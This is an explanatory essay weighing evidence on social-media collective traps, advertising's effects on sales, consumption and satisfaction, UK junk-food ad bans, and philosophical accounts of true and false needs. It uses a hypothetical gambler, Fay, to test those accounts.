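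The usual measure of consumer surplus would count the $55 as TikTok's benefit to its average user, but the $55 is the difference between using TikTok and being the only one left out. If we count a campus without TikTok as zero, the average user is at −$24 with the app and would be at about −$79 without it while everyone else stayed on. This closely resembles case B of Ana's watch, in which going without hurts. We can see this in the students' answers, though we couldn't in Ana's purchases, because the researchers asked about a world in which nobody had the product.

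People who didn't use the apps confirmed that staying off has a downside. On average, they would pay $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished an app didn't exist why they still used it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction.

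Some of this might just be dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. On average, students wanted to be paid before they would accept everyone losing these apps.

The middle row of the table makes the trap look harder to escape. Even with many of their fellow students gone, the average TikTok user would still have wanted to be paid $39 to leave. So if a campus agreed to quit, many students would be tempted to go back, just as Dana would be tempted to buy the larger car if Eli promised not to. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy being among the few who still have access.

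Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Some 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, but only 46% of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user would need to be paid $10 to accept it. The order reversed on a simpler question. When asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. The first question concerned a month without the app on one campus and the second a world without it, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely heavily on the exact sums.

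The researchers never carried out a mass deactivation. They told students they would do so at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but they didn't get near that anywhere. On average, the company that supplied the participants had signed up only 7% of a university's undergraduates, yet participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of success at 45%. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that this approach comes close to deception. Because the deactivation never happened, nobody has checked whether students would feel better after a month without the apps or would miss them.

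The sample is another weakness. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part.

An early draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), gave slightly different sums of $59 for quitting TikTok while others stay and $28 for everyone to quit. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* (Donaldson, 2026) repeats those figures.

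*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 800 Chicago undergraduates who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. There was no control group, so part of the shift may have had other causes. Still, if a group leaves one app and gathers on another, its members may be just as trapped there. Bursztyn founded and runs Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take time off social media together, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that people want to leave as a group.

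Traps may exist outside social media. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned products from a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without that brand, and 91% of iPhone owners said they would rather Apple released a new model every two years than every year. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, but the iPhone result is still striking because owners could simply skip a model.

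### What would happen without a manipulator?

If every seller stopped trying to influence what people want and just put goods on a shelf with a price, Dana and Eli's contest would continue, since it needs only a larger car and a neighbour who can see it. British number plates show roughly when a car was first registered, and car makers didn't have to arrange that. People would also keep getting used to their incomes, as they presumably did before there were advertisements.

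Wanting without liking is different because it depends so much on cues. It can occur without a manipulator, since nobody intended Parkinson's drugs to turn patients into compulsive shoppers. In ordinary life, though, someone has usually chosen the cues, for example by putting chocolate next to the till. If cue-driven wants make up a large part of what people buy, sellers probably play a large role in creating those wants.

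A collective trap could form around an app whose makers wanted only to please its users, if enough people joined for the rest to feel left out. Donaldson, reporting research from the University of New South Wales, makes a similar point: platforms can keep people without addicting them, as long as leaving is worse than staying. But a company that notices this can make more money by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X doesn't show them full threads, restrictions that don't improve either app for its users.

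Understanding the process won't necessarily help the people caught up in it. A shopper who realizes that the chocolate by the till is a lure can choose another queue, but Dana can fully understand her contest with Eli and still do best by buying the car. To stop, she needs Eli to stop too, and reason to believe he won't start again.

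## How much does advertising change what people want?

Wants can grow without anyone steering them, but companies still spend heavily to influence them. American firms spent $256 billion on advertising in 2019, including $66 billion on television, according to *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021). This spending shows only that firms hope advertising works. To measure its effect, researchers have to estimate what people would have bought without it.

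### Television and the weekly shop

The effect of advertising is hard to measure because firms advertise where and when people are already inclined to buy. An ice-cream maker that advertises in July will sell more that month whether or not the advertisements work. Shapiro and colleagues studied 288 American brands of packaged goods, such as food and drink, using weekly sales from more than 12,000 shops between 2010 and 2014. To separate the effect of advertising from existing demand, they compared each shop with itself over time and adjusted for the season, the month, prices and rivals' advertising.

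The differences in advertising that remained were largely accidental. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of television advertising well in advance, often in bulk, and stations sell off leftover slots cheaply. A soup maker might run more advertisements in Denver than in Phoenix one week only because Denver had slots to spare. If soup sales then rise in Denver, the advertisements are the likely reason. As a check, the researchers also compared counties on either side of the border between two television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of the same advertising, and found almost identical results.

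The median advertising elasticity was 0.014, so 1% more advertising raised a typical brand's sales by 0.014% over the following year. At that elasticity, doubling advertising raises sales by about 1% (2^0.014 ≈ 1.01). At the median price elasticity in the same data, the soup maker could get the same increase by cutting its price by about 0.6%.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Rise in sales if advertising doubles |
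|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues, median brand | 0.014 | 1.0% |
| The same study, mean | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| Lodish and colleagues, mean for established products | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Averages of earlier published studies | over 0.15 | over 11% |

Two thirds of the 288 estimates could not be distinguished from zero, though some of those advertisements may have had effects too small for the study to detect. But when Shapiro and colleagues kept only the brands for which they had a reasonable chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05, the median estimate fell to 0.0085, so imprecise data probably don't explain the small effects.

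The Lodish figure comes from experiments in the 1980s that used cable television to show randomly chosen households different amounts of advertising. Random assignment removes the ice-cream problem, but each test could include only about 3,000 households. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that television advertising may have become less effective since then. They are more suspicious of the averages above 0.15, because journals may prefer to publish studies that find large effects.

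Advertising with effects this small rarely pays for itself. For a brand with the sample's median sales of $341 million a year and median television budget of $10.5 million, doubling the budget would cost another $10.5 million and add about $3.3 million in sales, of which perhaps $1 million would be profit. Shapiro and colleagues calculated what each firm gained from the advertisements it ran in a given week, and found that more than 80% of brands lost money on them. This differs from Dixit and Norman's model, in which a monopolist advertises more than is good for society but profits from doing so.

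Firms may keep doing this because managers fear for their careers if they report that their campaigns didn't work. Many managers may also rely on analyses that attribute July sales to July advertisements, and some firms may want things from advertising other than sales. About a third of the brands also seemed better off with their whole year's advertising than with none, even if they would have done better still with less.

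### What the sales of a brand leave out

Even if more advertising has only a small effect, all of a brand's advertising together can have a larger one. The formula that Shapiro and colleagues fitted implies that a brand with the median elasticity and the median amount of advertising would sell about 8% less if it stopped all television advertising. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, because the median brand's accumulated stock of advertising typically varied by only about 3% of its average level after the researchers' adjustments.

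The brands were also nearly all well established. Most Americans already know whether they like tinned soup, so they have little to learn from another advertisement for it. Someone who has never heard of robot vacuum cleaners might learn from an advertisement that they exist, and start to want one. The study also covers television, not social media feeds or chatbots, where a seller can tailor the message to one person.

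Advertising's effect on a whole category of products is harder still to study. If every soup maker advertises, each may take few customers from the others, but together they may persuade people to eat more soup. Shapiro and colleagues estimated how a brand's sales responded to its largest rival's advertising. The effects centred on zero but varied widely. In some markets the rival's advertisements seem to have drawn customers away from the brand, and in others they may have brought new customers to the whole category, so the average doesn't show whether advertising makes people want more of a product overall.

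This method would miss almost all slow cultural change, because the researchers' adjustments remove any influence that is the same everywhere, and their model allows an advertisement to affect sales for only a year. If decades of advertising had led Americans to think of cereal as breakfast, for example, they would now eat it in both Denver and Phoenix, in weeks with many advertisements and weeks with few.

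### Tastes that move house

*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) examines long-term influences on brand choice, using consumers' life histories and their purchases of packaged goods. Brands are often much more popular in some states than in others, so people who move between states can help show whether past surroundings still affect what they buy. Two neighbours in the same town see the same shelves and prices. If one of them grew up in another state and still buys the brand that is popular there, that person's past in the other state is a likely reason.

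When people moved to another state, their brand choices immediately shifted, on average, about 60% of the way toward those of their new neighbours. The rest of the gap took decades to close. For example, if a coffee brand had 60% of the market in one state and 40% in another, people who had just moved from the first state to the second would choose it for about 48% of their coffee purchases. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that past experience explains 40% of the geographic differences in brands' market shares.

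This helps explain why advertising can seem so weak from week to week. If people's brand choices depend on what they have bought and seen over many years, a few extra advertisements won't change them much, while a campaign at the right moment decades ago might still affect sales. But past experience also includes what people's parents bought and which brand reached the local shops first, and the comparison of movers doesn't separate advertising from these influences. Forming a lasting preference for one coffee over another is also a much smaller change in what people want than coming to want coffee at all.

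### Working more to spend more

*Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Molinari and Turino, 2018) gives the most ambitious estimate of advertising's effect on total spending. It fits a mathematical model of the American economy to quarterly figures for 1976 to 2006 and compares it with a version in which the government bans advertising. In the model, advertising raises consumption by 6.79% and hours worked by 11% in the long run, with wide 90% intervals of 0.4% to 17% for consumption and 1.6% to 25% for hours.

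Advertising makes people feel that they need more goods, so they offer to work longer to pay for them, a mechanism economists call "work and spend". The extra labour lowers wages by about 2.5%, which encourages firms to hire more people and produce more. Molinari and Turino consider this result consistent with Galbraith's argument. They also cite other evidence for the mechanism, including studies of television and household debt in 1950s America and of advertising and labour supply in Britain.

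The model assumes that advertising works by making people dissatisfied with what they have. In simplified form:

felt consumption = actual consumption − dissatisfaction caused by advertising

Suppose a family consumes 100 units and advertising creates 5 units of dissatisfaction. The family now feels as it would have felt with 95. It works longer to consume 104, which feels like 99. It ends up with more goods, but less free time and slightly less satisfaction than before. This is case B of Ana's watch, applied to the whole economy.

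Competition between advertisers weakens the effect, because one firm's advertisements partly cancel another's. Molinari and Turino calculate that if advertisements cancelled out completely, advertising would reduce consumption by about 1.6%, because its only effect would be to take workers away from making things. They estimate that the economy is somewhat closer to full cancellation than to none.

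Molinari and Turino find that advertising leaves households worse off. The loss is equivalent to 5.3% of their consumption when judged by the tastes people would have had without advertising, and 1.2% when judged by the tastes they have with it. Each comparison holds tastes fixed, so neither counts any pleasure that the advertisements themselves might add. If advertisements also gave people a warm feeling about the things they already owned, without making it any more worthwhile to buy another, people would work the same hours and buy the same goods. The model would fit the figures equally well, yet people might be better off than under a ban. Molinari and Turino assume this doesn't happen, so their model can't be evidence that advertising works as in case B.

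The size of the effect depends on a further assumption, that firms advertise up to the point where it stops being profitable. Molinari and Turino use this assumption to infer how strongly people respond to advertising from how much American firms spent on it, rather than measuring the response directly. If most firms overspend, as Shapiro and colleagues found, this method overstates the power of advertising. In the model, a 1% increase in the accumulated stock of advertising raises consumption by about 0.1%, which is some seven times the median elasticity for the packaged-goods brands.

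### Advertising and life satisfaction

Researchers can use surveys to test whether advertising makes people dissatisfied. In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) compared annual advertising spending in 27 European countries with how about 900,000 people rated their satisfaction with life, on a four-point scale, between 1980 and 2011. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all the countries in a given year, and people's age, marriage, education and employment. When a country's advertising spending rose, its people tended to report lower satisfaction over the next few years.

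Michel and colleagues estimate that doubling advertising would lower satisfaction by 3%, or 0.09 points. They compare this with half the difference marriage makes and a quarter of the difference unemployment makes. Applying their logarithmic formula directly to a doubling gives a fall closer to 0.07 points. Either would be a large effect for something most people try to ignore.

The researchers acknowledge that their results can't strictly establish causation. The business cycle could also explain them, because firms advertise more in a boom and people are unhappier in the slump that follows. But the result held when the researchers adjusted for national income in the current year and the two before it. They also found no sign that changes in satisfaction came before changes in advertising.

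Other weaknesses are harder to remove. Everyone in a country has the same advertising figure in a given year, so the 900,000 answers provide at most a few hundred separate observations of advertising. Any other change that came along with advertising, such as easier credit, could explain the result. When the researchers looked at each medium separately, newspapers and magazines had large and significant negative effects, while television, radio and cinema did not. This is odd if advertising makes people unhappy by showing them lives they can't afford, since television seems better suited to that than newspapers.

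The finding also seems hard to reconcile with the packaged-goods results, but both could be true. Doubling a country's advertising could noticeably lower people's satisfaction even if doubling one brand's advertising barely changes its sales. Cal, who never bought the watch, was £50 worse off in case B, and his discontent didn't show up in anybody's sales. Rival campaigns might likewise cancel out each other's effect on sales while each leaves people a little less pleased with what they own. This possibility is a reason to run the four-group experiment on Ana's watch, but it doesn't justify confidence in the European figures.

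### Taking the advertisements away

Governments sometimes remove a whole category of advertisements at once, which studies of single brands can't reproduce. In February 2019, Transport for London banned advertisements for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar from its trains, stations and bus stops. In *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement*, Yau, Berger and colleagues (2022) followed the shopping of 977 households in London and 993 in the north of England. To estimate what Londoners would have bought without the ban, they extended London's earlier trend and added the changes they saw in the north.

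The London households bought 6.7% fewer calories from foods covered by the advertising ban than this estimate, or about 1,000 fewer calories per household per week. For chocolate and sweets, the difference was 19.4%. Purchases were rising in both places, so the ban coincided with slower growth rather than a fall. The households scanned only what they brought home, so the figures leave out anything they ate on the way.

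This effect is surprisingly large. Transport for London's sites account for about 40% of London's spending on outdoor advertising, and Londoners could still see chocolate advertisements on television and on their phones. With an elasticity of 0.014, cutting *all* advertising by 40% would reduce sales by less than 1%. One possible explanation is that banning advertisements for a whole category has more effect than a cut by one brand, because rivals cannot advertise their own chocolate instead. Another is that something else changed in London.

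Evidence from a similar policy in Bristol makes that second possibility harder to dismiss. Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks*, used much the same method and found no evidence that people bought less of the restricted food. Bristol households bought 6.1% more calories from it than expected, with a 95% interval from 0.7% less to 12.9% more. The council owns only about 30% of the city's outdoor advertising space, so a weak effect would not be surprising. But removing advertisements presumably didn't make people buy more of the food. If the method can produce a 6% gap for unrelated reasons, London's 6.7% is weaker evidence than it seemed. The London study did have more than four times as many households under the ban, though, so chance is a less likely explanation for its result.

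National rules have often led advertisers to move their advertisements instead of withdrawing them. In 2007, the UK restricted junk-food advertisements in children's television programmes. The communications regulator, Ofcom, estimated that children saw 34% fewer of them. Yau and colleagues cite independent research which found that advertisers had switched to programmes for mixed audiences and children's overall exposure hadn't changed. Chile went further, and Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that by 2019 children there saw 73% fewer television advertisements for the regulated products. But Chile introduced warning labels and school sales restrictions in the same reforms, so it is hard to say how much the advertising limits improved diets.

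### The British limits of 2026

Since 5 January 2026, the UK has banned advertisements for "less healthy" food and drink on television before 9pm and in paid online media at any time. The government's *Landmark junk food ad ban to protect kids' health* forecasts that this will remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and reduce the number of children with obesity by 20,000.

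Divided among the UK's 12 million children (Parker, 2019), the forecast 7.2 billion calories a year comes to 600 each, or fewer than two a day. DHSC and DCMS's *Equality assessment* (2021), from the government departments behind the policy, warns against using such an average because some children see far more advertisements than others, and children who are already overweight may respond to them more strongly. The benefit could therefore be worthwhile for some children even though the average is small.

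Even the number of advertisements was uncertain. An analysis for the government put children's online exposure at 730 million junk-food advertisements a year, just over one per child per week. Parker, who had spent 25 years in digital advertising, found this implausible. Evidence from a later consultation raised the figure for 2017 to 15.1 billion, about twenty times as many.

The effect of each advertisement is also uncertain. DCMS's *Introducing a 2100-0530 watershed on TV and online restriction for paid advertising* (2021) based its health forecast on laboratory studies of what children eat soon after watching advertisements, and assumed that the reduction in what they eat would last for life. Its estimate of the policy's net value ranges from a loss of £627 million to a gain of nearly £3.6 billion. SLG Economics, a consultancy whose report appears on the online-advertising trade body's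 website, argued that children who eat more at one meal eat less at the next. It estimated that an online ban would reduce intake by only 0.13 calories per child per day. The trade body's members stood to lose money from a ban, but the objection about later meals is reasonable.

Rai (2026), in *UK enforces strict junk food ad ban on daytime TV*, reports a recent University of Liverpool experiment in which children aged 7 to 15 ate about 130 more calories in a day after watching five minutes of junk-food advertisements. The effect also appeared when the advertisements used only a brand's colours or jingle and showed no food. These results cover only one day, and children might make up for the extra calories by eating less on the next.

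This last result matters because the British limits cover only advertisements for what the advertising regulator, the ASA, calls "identifiable" products. The UK government's 2025 regulations exempt brand advertising, so a burger chain can still advertise its name before 9pm. The World Cancer Research Fund (2026) said that this exemption had significantly weakened the law, which is correct if the Liverpool result holds outside the laboratory.

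The first evidence since January is about the advertisements, not what children eat. *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that System1, a company that tests advertisements, found an average fall of 8.3% in its predictor of short-term sales for the affected food categories. Its score for long-term brand building was broadly unchanged. System1 says firms now rely less on mouth-watering close-ups and more on stories and characters. Its figures are predictions based on ratings that it sells, not measured sales.

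Plenty of food advertising also remains legal. Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) examined the advertisements shown before 9pm during the final of Britain's Got Talent. Seven identifiable products passed the 2004–5 nutrition score used in the current rules. The campaign group estimated that six of them, including burgers and crisps, would fail the government's updated version. One evening's television is a small sample, and the group wants stricter rules, but the example shows that a ban's effect may depend heavily on which products the government counts as unhealthy. Even a strict ban could achieve less than hoped if firms respond by cutting their prices, as Dubois and colleagues' simulation for potato chips suggested.

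### Can producers determine what people want?

The American sales figures for established brands strongly support Hayek's 1961 claim that no producer determines what people want. A firm that doubles its television advertising and sells 1% more soup is not controlling anybody's tastes. The finding that most firms overspend on advertising also weakens the common objection that companies wouldn't pay so much for it unless it worked.

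Galbraith's active route, in which advertising creates new wants, requires advertising to do more than move customers from one brand to another. A campaign that persuades people to switch soups doesn't create a want that the economy must then work to satisfy. In Molinari and Turino's model, advertising does raise consumption across the whole economy. But even if we accept the model's central estimate, abolishing advertising would lower consumption by 6% to 7%, or a little over three years of growth at 2% a year. That would be a large effect for one industry, and the extra hours worked because of advertising would matter to the people working them. But it is much too small to explain most of what people in rich countries want beyond food and shelter. If Galbraith is right that production creates the wants it satisfies, it must do so mostly through emulation.

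His shorter argument, that a want can't be urgent if a firm has to talk people into it, is no stronger. The typical packaged-goods brand would apparently keep most of its sales without television advertisements. By his own test, that suggests people's wants for these goods don't depend on that persuasion, although other marketing may contribute.

But Hayek's claim is about single producers. He accepted that producers jointly shape tastes, and this joint effect is the one researchers have measured least well. The London study suggests that removing a whole category of advertisements might have a larger effect than the brand figures predict, but the Bristol study gives reason to doubt this. A larger trial in which cities adopt the same ban at randomly chosen dates could help settle the question.

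Hayek also had in mind a buyer who compares rival offers and learns from other people's experience. A seven-year-old watching a food advertisement does little of either. In 2021 the British government said that the evidence on adults was too inconclusive to include in its health estimates, but that the laboratory evidence that children eat more after watching food advertisements was strong enough to act on. One can therefore accept Hayek's argument about adults and still favour limits on advertising to children, though the government forecast that its limits would reduce what the average child eats by only about two calories a day.

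## Who can say which wants go against a person's interests?

Parents can decide what is good for a seven-year-old, but it's harder to say who should judge for an adult. The independence claim is that people's interests don't steer what an economy makes and sells. Nobody can test it without some way of telling what is good for people.

If people judge for themselves whether a want goes against their interests, they will rarely find fault with a successful seller, because a buyer whose wants the seller has shaped will usually say she is glad of the product. Anyone else who judges for them may be wrong or have an ulterior motive, and may go on to take the product away. That would be paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

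### Marcuse's missing judge

Herbert Marcuse, who thought that "false needs" keep people content in a repressive society, asked what tribunal could claim the authority to decide which needs are true. He answered that none could, and that any such tribunal would be "reprehensible". He thought individuals have to decide for themselves, but "only in the last analysis", once they are free to give their own answer. He didn't accept their answer as their own while others manipulated them "down to their very instincts".

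Critics call this circular. People can't say which of their needs are false until they are free, and they can't free themselves until they notice that they are unfree. But Marcuse thinks their false needs stop them from noticing. He asks how they could create the conditions of freedom by themselves, and doesn't have an answer. He also gives no test for when someone is free enough to judge, so a follower of Marcuse can discount the judgment of a factory worker who still likes her car and accept that of one who has come to hate hers.

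The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought Marcuse had found a bad way out of the circle. MacIntyre (1969), in *On Marcuse*, reviewed Marcuse's later *An Essay on Liberation* for The New York Review of Books. By his account, Marcuse held that most people cannot even feel their true needs, so a radical minority must voice those needs for them. MacIntyre called this a belief in dictatorship by a minority and answered that "one cannot liberate people from above". He also argued that people stay rational only by exposing their beliefs to criticism. A minority that may suppress harmful opinions loses its best means of finding out that it's wrong.

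This is harsh on Marcuse, who in 1964 had rejected the tribunal outright. But without a tribunal, he had a standard that nobody could yet apply. In *Human Needs and Politics*, Fitzgerald (1985) raises another objection, that Marcuse treats statements about people's true needs as facts although they contain a view of how people ought to live. For instance, Marcuse judges needs by "the optimal development of the individual", but people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about what that is.

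### Heller and the dictatorship over needs

Ágnes Heller, a Hungarian philosopher and student of György Lukács, came from a country where officials decided what people needed. In *The Theory of Need in Marx* (1976), she argued that all human needs are social. Nature only sets a limit, since people who don't eat will die. *Heller on Needs, or How to Think Radically in a Quantified World* (Caiconte, 2022) quotes her attack on self-appointed representatives of society who "take it upon themselves to decide the needs of the majority". She wrote that they pursue needs the majority supposedly has but doesn't recognize, and neglect the needs it actually has.

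In a later essay, *Can "True" and "False" Needs Be Posited?*, Heller asked how a theorist could know which needs are false. Theorists who say that society has distorted everyone else's needs have to explain how they themselves avoided this distortion. She concluded that all the needs people feel are real and deserve recognition, with the exception, taken from Kant, that nobody has a claim to satisfy a need by using another person as a mere means. No society can meet every need at once, so she wanted citizens to settle the priorities by democratic debate.

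Jacobin's *Ágnes Heller's Theory of Need Is a Vital Political Tool* reads her in almost the opposite way, as offering a way to separate essential needs from artificial ones in an ecological crisis. The 1976 book gives this reading some support, because it contrasts the endless need for money and possessions with needs such as free time, which money can't measure. But a person can think free time is better than a third television without wanting anyone to ration televisions.

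Heller left Hungary in the late 1970s with her husband, Ferenc Fehér, and their colleague György Márkus. *Totalitaryzm w świetle teorii krytycznej* (2016) notes that their circle's theoretical differences were becoming more obvious while its members worked out a joint theory of the regimes they had left. The three published it as *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983). In their account, a self-selecting ruling group directly controlled what the economy produced and who got it. The state posed as a stern but kindly father, so its subjects owed a flat, a coat or a theatre ticket to its care rather than to any right or fair exchange. Heller, Fehér and Márkus thought the system's notorious inefficiency helped the government keep control of people by continually putting off their needs.

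If they were right, production can fail to serve people's interests without advertisements, or even much of a market. Shoppers in these countries had less protection than Hayek's consumer, who can at least buy a rival's product. Abolishing the market also did not remove dubious pleasures such as gambling. The Soviet state outlawed casinos but launched its own popular lottery in 1970.

People sometimes ask for this kind of authority. *Paternalism as a mode of legitimation in Soviet-type societies* (Fehér, 1982) describes how the sans-culottes, the radical poor of revolutionary Paris, were short of bread in 1793–4 and demanded a paternal state that would rule by terror. That state killed some of them. It is also hard to know what other people want. According to Links, a socialist journal, Fehér and his co-authors believed in 1981 that eastern Europe had no substantial popular will to restore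 capitalism. Capitalism was back within about ten years, though people still disagree about how many had wanted it and how many had only wanted the dictatorship to end.

### A gambler who wants to keep playing

Fay takes home £2,000 a month and plays a slot-machine game on her phone most evenings. On average, the game pays back 95p of every pound she stakes. She makes about 10,000 spins a month at £1 each, so she loses about £500. She is two months behind with her rent. She started during a year of night shifts, when her friends were asleep and a gambling app sent her free spins. She says she enjoys the game and wants to keep playing.

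By Heller's rule, Fay's need to play is real, and it deserves recognition because she isn't using anyone as a mere means. (The company's need for her money might not deserve it.) But a friend would still wonder whether playing is good for her, and might ask what she needs, what she would want if she knew more, whether she approves of her desire to play, or how she came to have it.

### Health, housing and harm

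Len Doyal and Ian Gough count two needs as universal, health and the competence to make choices. From these they derive more specific needs, including adequate housing, economic security and close relationships. They define serious harm as a severe limit on a person's ability to take part in social life. Fay may lose her home through gambling, so by this standard her gambling goes against her interests even if she disagrees.

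David Wiggins's account gives the same result. Roughly, he holds that people need something if they would be harmed without it in any realistic and acceptable future. Fay would be harmed without somewhere to live, but probably not without the game. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds Wiggins's account inadequate and holds that someone needs a thing when the expected quality of their life depends on it in a certain way. It's difficult to see how this definition could put the game ahead of the rent.

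An objective standard is useful because researchers can apply it without asking people what they want. Soper explains in *A Theory of Human Need* that Doyal and Gough compared groups of countries on a wide range of welfare statistics and used Sweden, the best average performer, as their benchmark. Soper admires the project but thinks applying a theory of needs in such detail is "fraught with problems". National averages, for example, can't show how far behind with the rent someone must be before she counts as seriously harmed.

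Boss, in *Needs in Political Theory*, makes a more basic objection: theorists who look for a foundation outside politics end up with either abstract claims about human nature or the arbitrary standards of one culture. A list of needs that is true of everybody gives little guidance on what to do, and a more detailed list may describe only how people live in one place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a Bedouin who claims to need camels and a young New Yorker who claims to need good internet access. This is a smaller problem for Fay's case than for lists of needs, because eviction would be bad for her whether she lived among the Bedouin or in New York.

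The standard is too lenient once people's basic needs are secure. Suppose Fay inherits a house and a comfortable income but still spends every evening on the game, which she now finds dull. She is healthy, competent and solvent, so she has no unmet need, but she is wasting her evenings. Much of what critics of consumer society complain about happens to people like her. The standard can also be too strict, because a mountaineer may reasonably risk her health for a climb.

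The people who apply an objective standard are usually doctors, statisticians and officials. Doyal and Gough want them to combine their expertise with what ordinary people know about their own lives.

### If she knew more

According to the informed-desire standard, people's interests consist of what they would want if they understood the relevant facts. Suppose Fay wants to play a slot game because it hasn't paid out for an hour and she thinks it is due for a win. It isn't, because each spin is independent of the last. If learning this would end her desire to play, the desire comes from a mistake, and satisfying it probably does her little good.

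The philosopher David Braybrooke used a similar idea against advertising in 1967, arguing that even a sincere statement such as "I want this car" is open to revision. Buyers might want something quite different if they had better information, if marketing hadn't muddled their values and if companies offered a wider choice. Arrington (1982) calls this claim empty in *Advertising and Behavior Control*. He argues that people in a tropical paradise wouldn't want shelter and immortals wouldn't want youth, but this is no criticism of wanting either.

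Arrington's reply works well against the appeal to wider choice, because almost any want would change if the options changed enough, but less well against the appeal to information. Telling Fay that she lost £6,000 last year informs her about the world she already lives in, as a warning about a wet floor would.

Arrington also points out that people often pay for feelings, and that these are real even when an advertisement's claims are fanciful. A man who buys a fashionable shirt to feel well dressed may get what he paid for. If a product fails to deliver the feeling, Arrington expects customers to stop buying it. By this argument, Fay could say that she spends her £500 on excitement, as other people spend money on opera tickets. But Berridge and Robinson's work on wanting without liking gives some reason to think that customers can keep buying something that doesn't satisfy them, and this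 is more likely with a gambling app that lights up Fay's phone every evening than with a shirt.

Fay's desire to gamble still meets the informed-desire standard if she knows the odds, has read her bank statements and wants to play anyway. A philosopher could set a stricter standard, for instance that she also vividly imagine being evicted. But then somebody has to guess what Fay would want if she met it, and the more this hypothetical Fay differs from the actual one, the less reason the actual Fay has to defer to her. The less demanding version needs no outside judge. The company can send Fay a monthly statement of her losses, and she can decide whether she still wants to play.

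### Wanting to want it

People have views about their own desires. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He imagined three drug addicts: one hates his craving and struggles against it, another is glad of it, and the third has no view either way. For Frankfurt, the addict who hates his craving is moved by a force that is in an important sense not his own.

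If Fay wishes she could stop wanting to play, this standard gives her friend good reason to support that wish. Fay can also act on it herself, without anyone else having to decide that gambling is bad for her. In Britain, a free scheme called GAMSTOP lets people bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years.

Arrington uses Frankfurt's idea to defend advertising. He argues that people accept most of the desires that advertisements give them, unlike a kleptomaniac who disowns the desire to steal and seeks treatment. He often buys the same product again "without regret or remorse", and takes this as a sign that the desire is his own. He agrees that advertising sometimes leads to compulsion, and would consider himself compelled if he bought a sports car knowing that paying for it would leave his family dangerously short of food. By that test, Fay is compelled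 if she plays even though she recognizes the rent as a good reason to stop.

Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, argues that Arrington has overlooked another second-order desire: many people strongly want others not to manipulate them without their knowledge and for no good reason. Suppose an advertisement makes a man want cola by linking it to an unconscious wish to be young. He may be content to want cola, but the way he came to want it conflicts with his desire not to be manipulated. Crisp adds that the man can't properly weigh his reasons for buying the drink because he doesn't know what they are.

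Arrington and Crisp also disagree about control. Arrington thinks advertisers control buyers only if they set out to bring about everything necessary for the purchase. Advertisers usually rely on desires that people already have, such as the desire for youth or adventure, so he thinks they merely influence buyers. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth recounts Crisp's counterexample of an evil genius who uses mind control to make someone dance a jig. The genius is plainly controlling his victim even if he exploits a desire the victim already had. Crisp seems right about what control means. But Arrington may still be right that advertisers seldom have this kind of control, since television advertising has so little effect on the sales of established brands.

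Crisp's addition may also condemn too much. Aylsworth imagines Samantha, who has tried everything to give up smoking and asks a hypnotist to make her quit by any means. He succeeds by using one of her unconscious fears. It would be absurd to say that he violated her autonomy, although Crisp could perhaps agree, since he includes the phrase "no good reason".

The more serious weakness is that a willing gambler passes Frankfurt's test. Fay may be proud of being a risk-taker and look down on people who save. Aylsworth cites the philosopher Richard Lippke's argument that advertising promotes a whole way of life, so that people judge their desires by standards they also got from advertising. We could ask whether Fay approves of her approval, but then we could ask the same about that second approval, and so on without end. The test is attractive because Fay applies it herself, but this also means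 it can't detect an influence that has shaped her approval as well as her desire.

### Where the want came from

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster thought it necessary to look at how people come to want things. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he discussed the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting their desires to the options they have. They don't notice themselves doing this, unlike when they deliberately try to want less.

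Fay started playing when she worked nights and had nobody to see. If she now says she prefers the game to company, that is weak evidence that the game is better for her, because she formed the preference when she had no company to choose. Her friend could see what happens after a few months of day shifts. If Fay starts going out again, the preference was probably adaptive. If she still stays in to play when she could easily see her friends, Elster's test no longer gives a reason to discount her preference, although by then playing may just be a habit.

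The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to women's lives. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer who carried bricks for years, was paid less than men, and seems to have accepted this as the way things were. If we measure welfare by satisfaction, Jayamma's lack of complaint counts in favour of her wages. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing.

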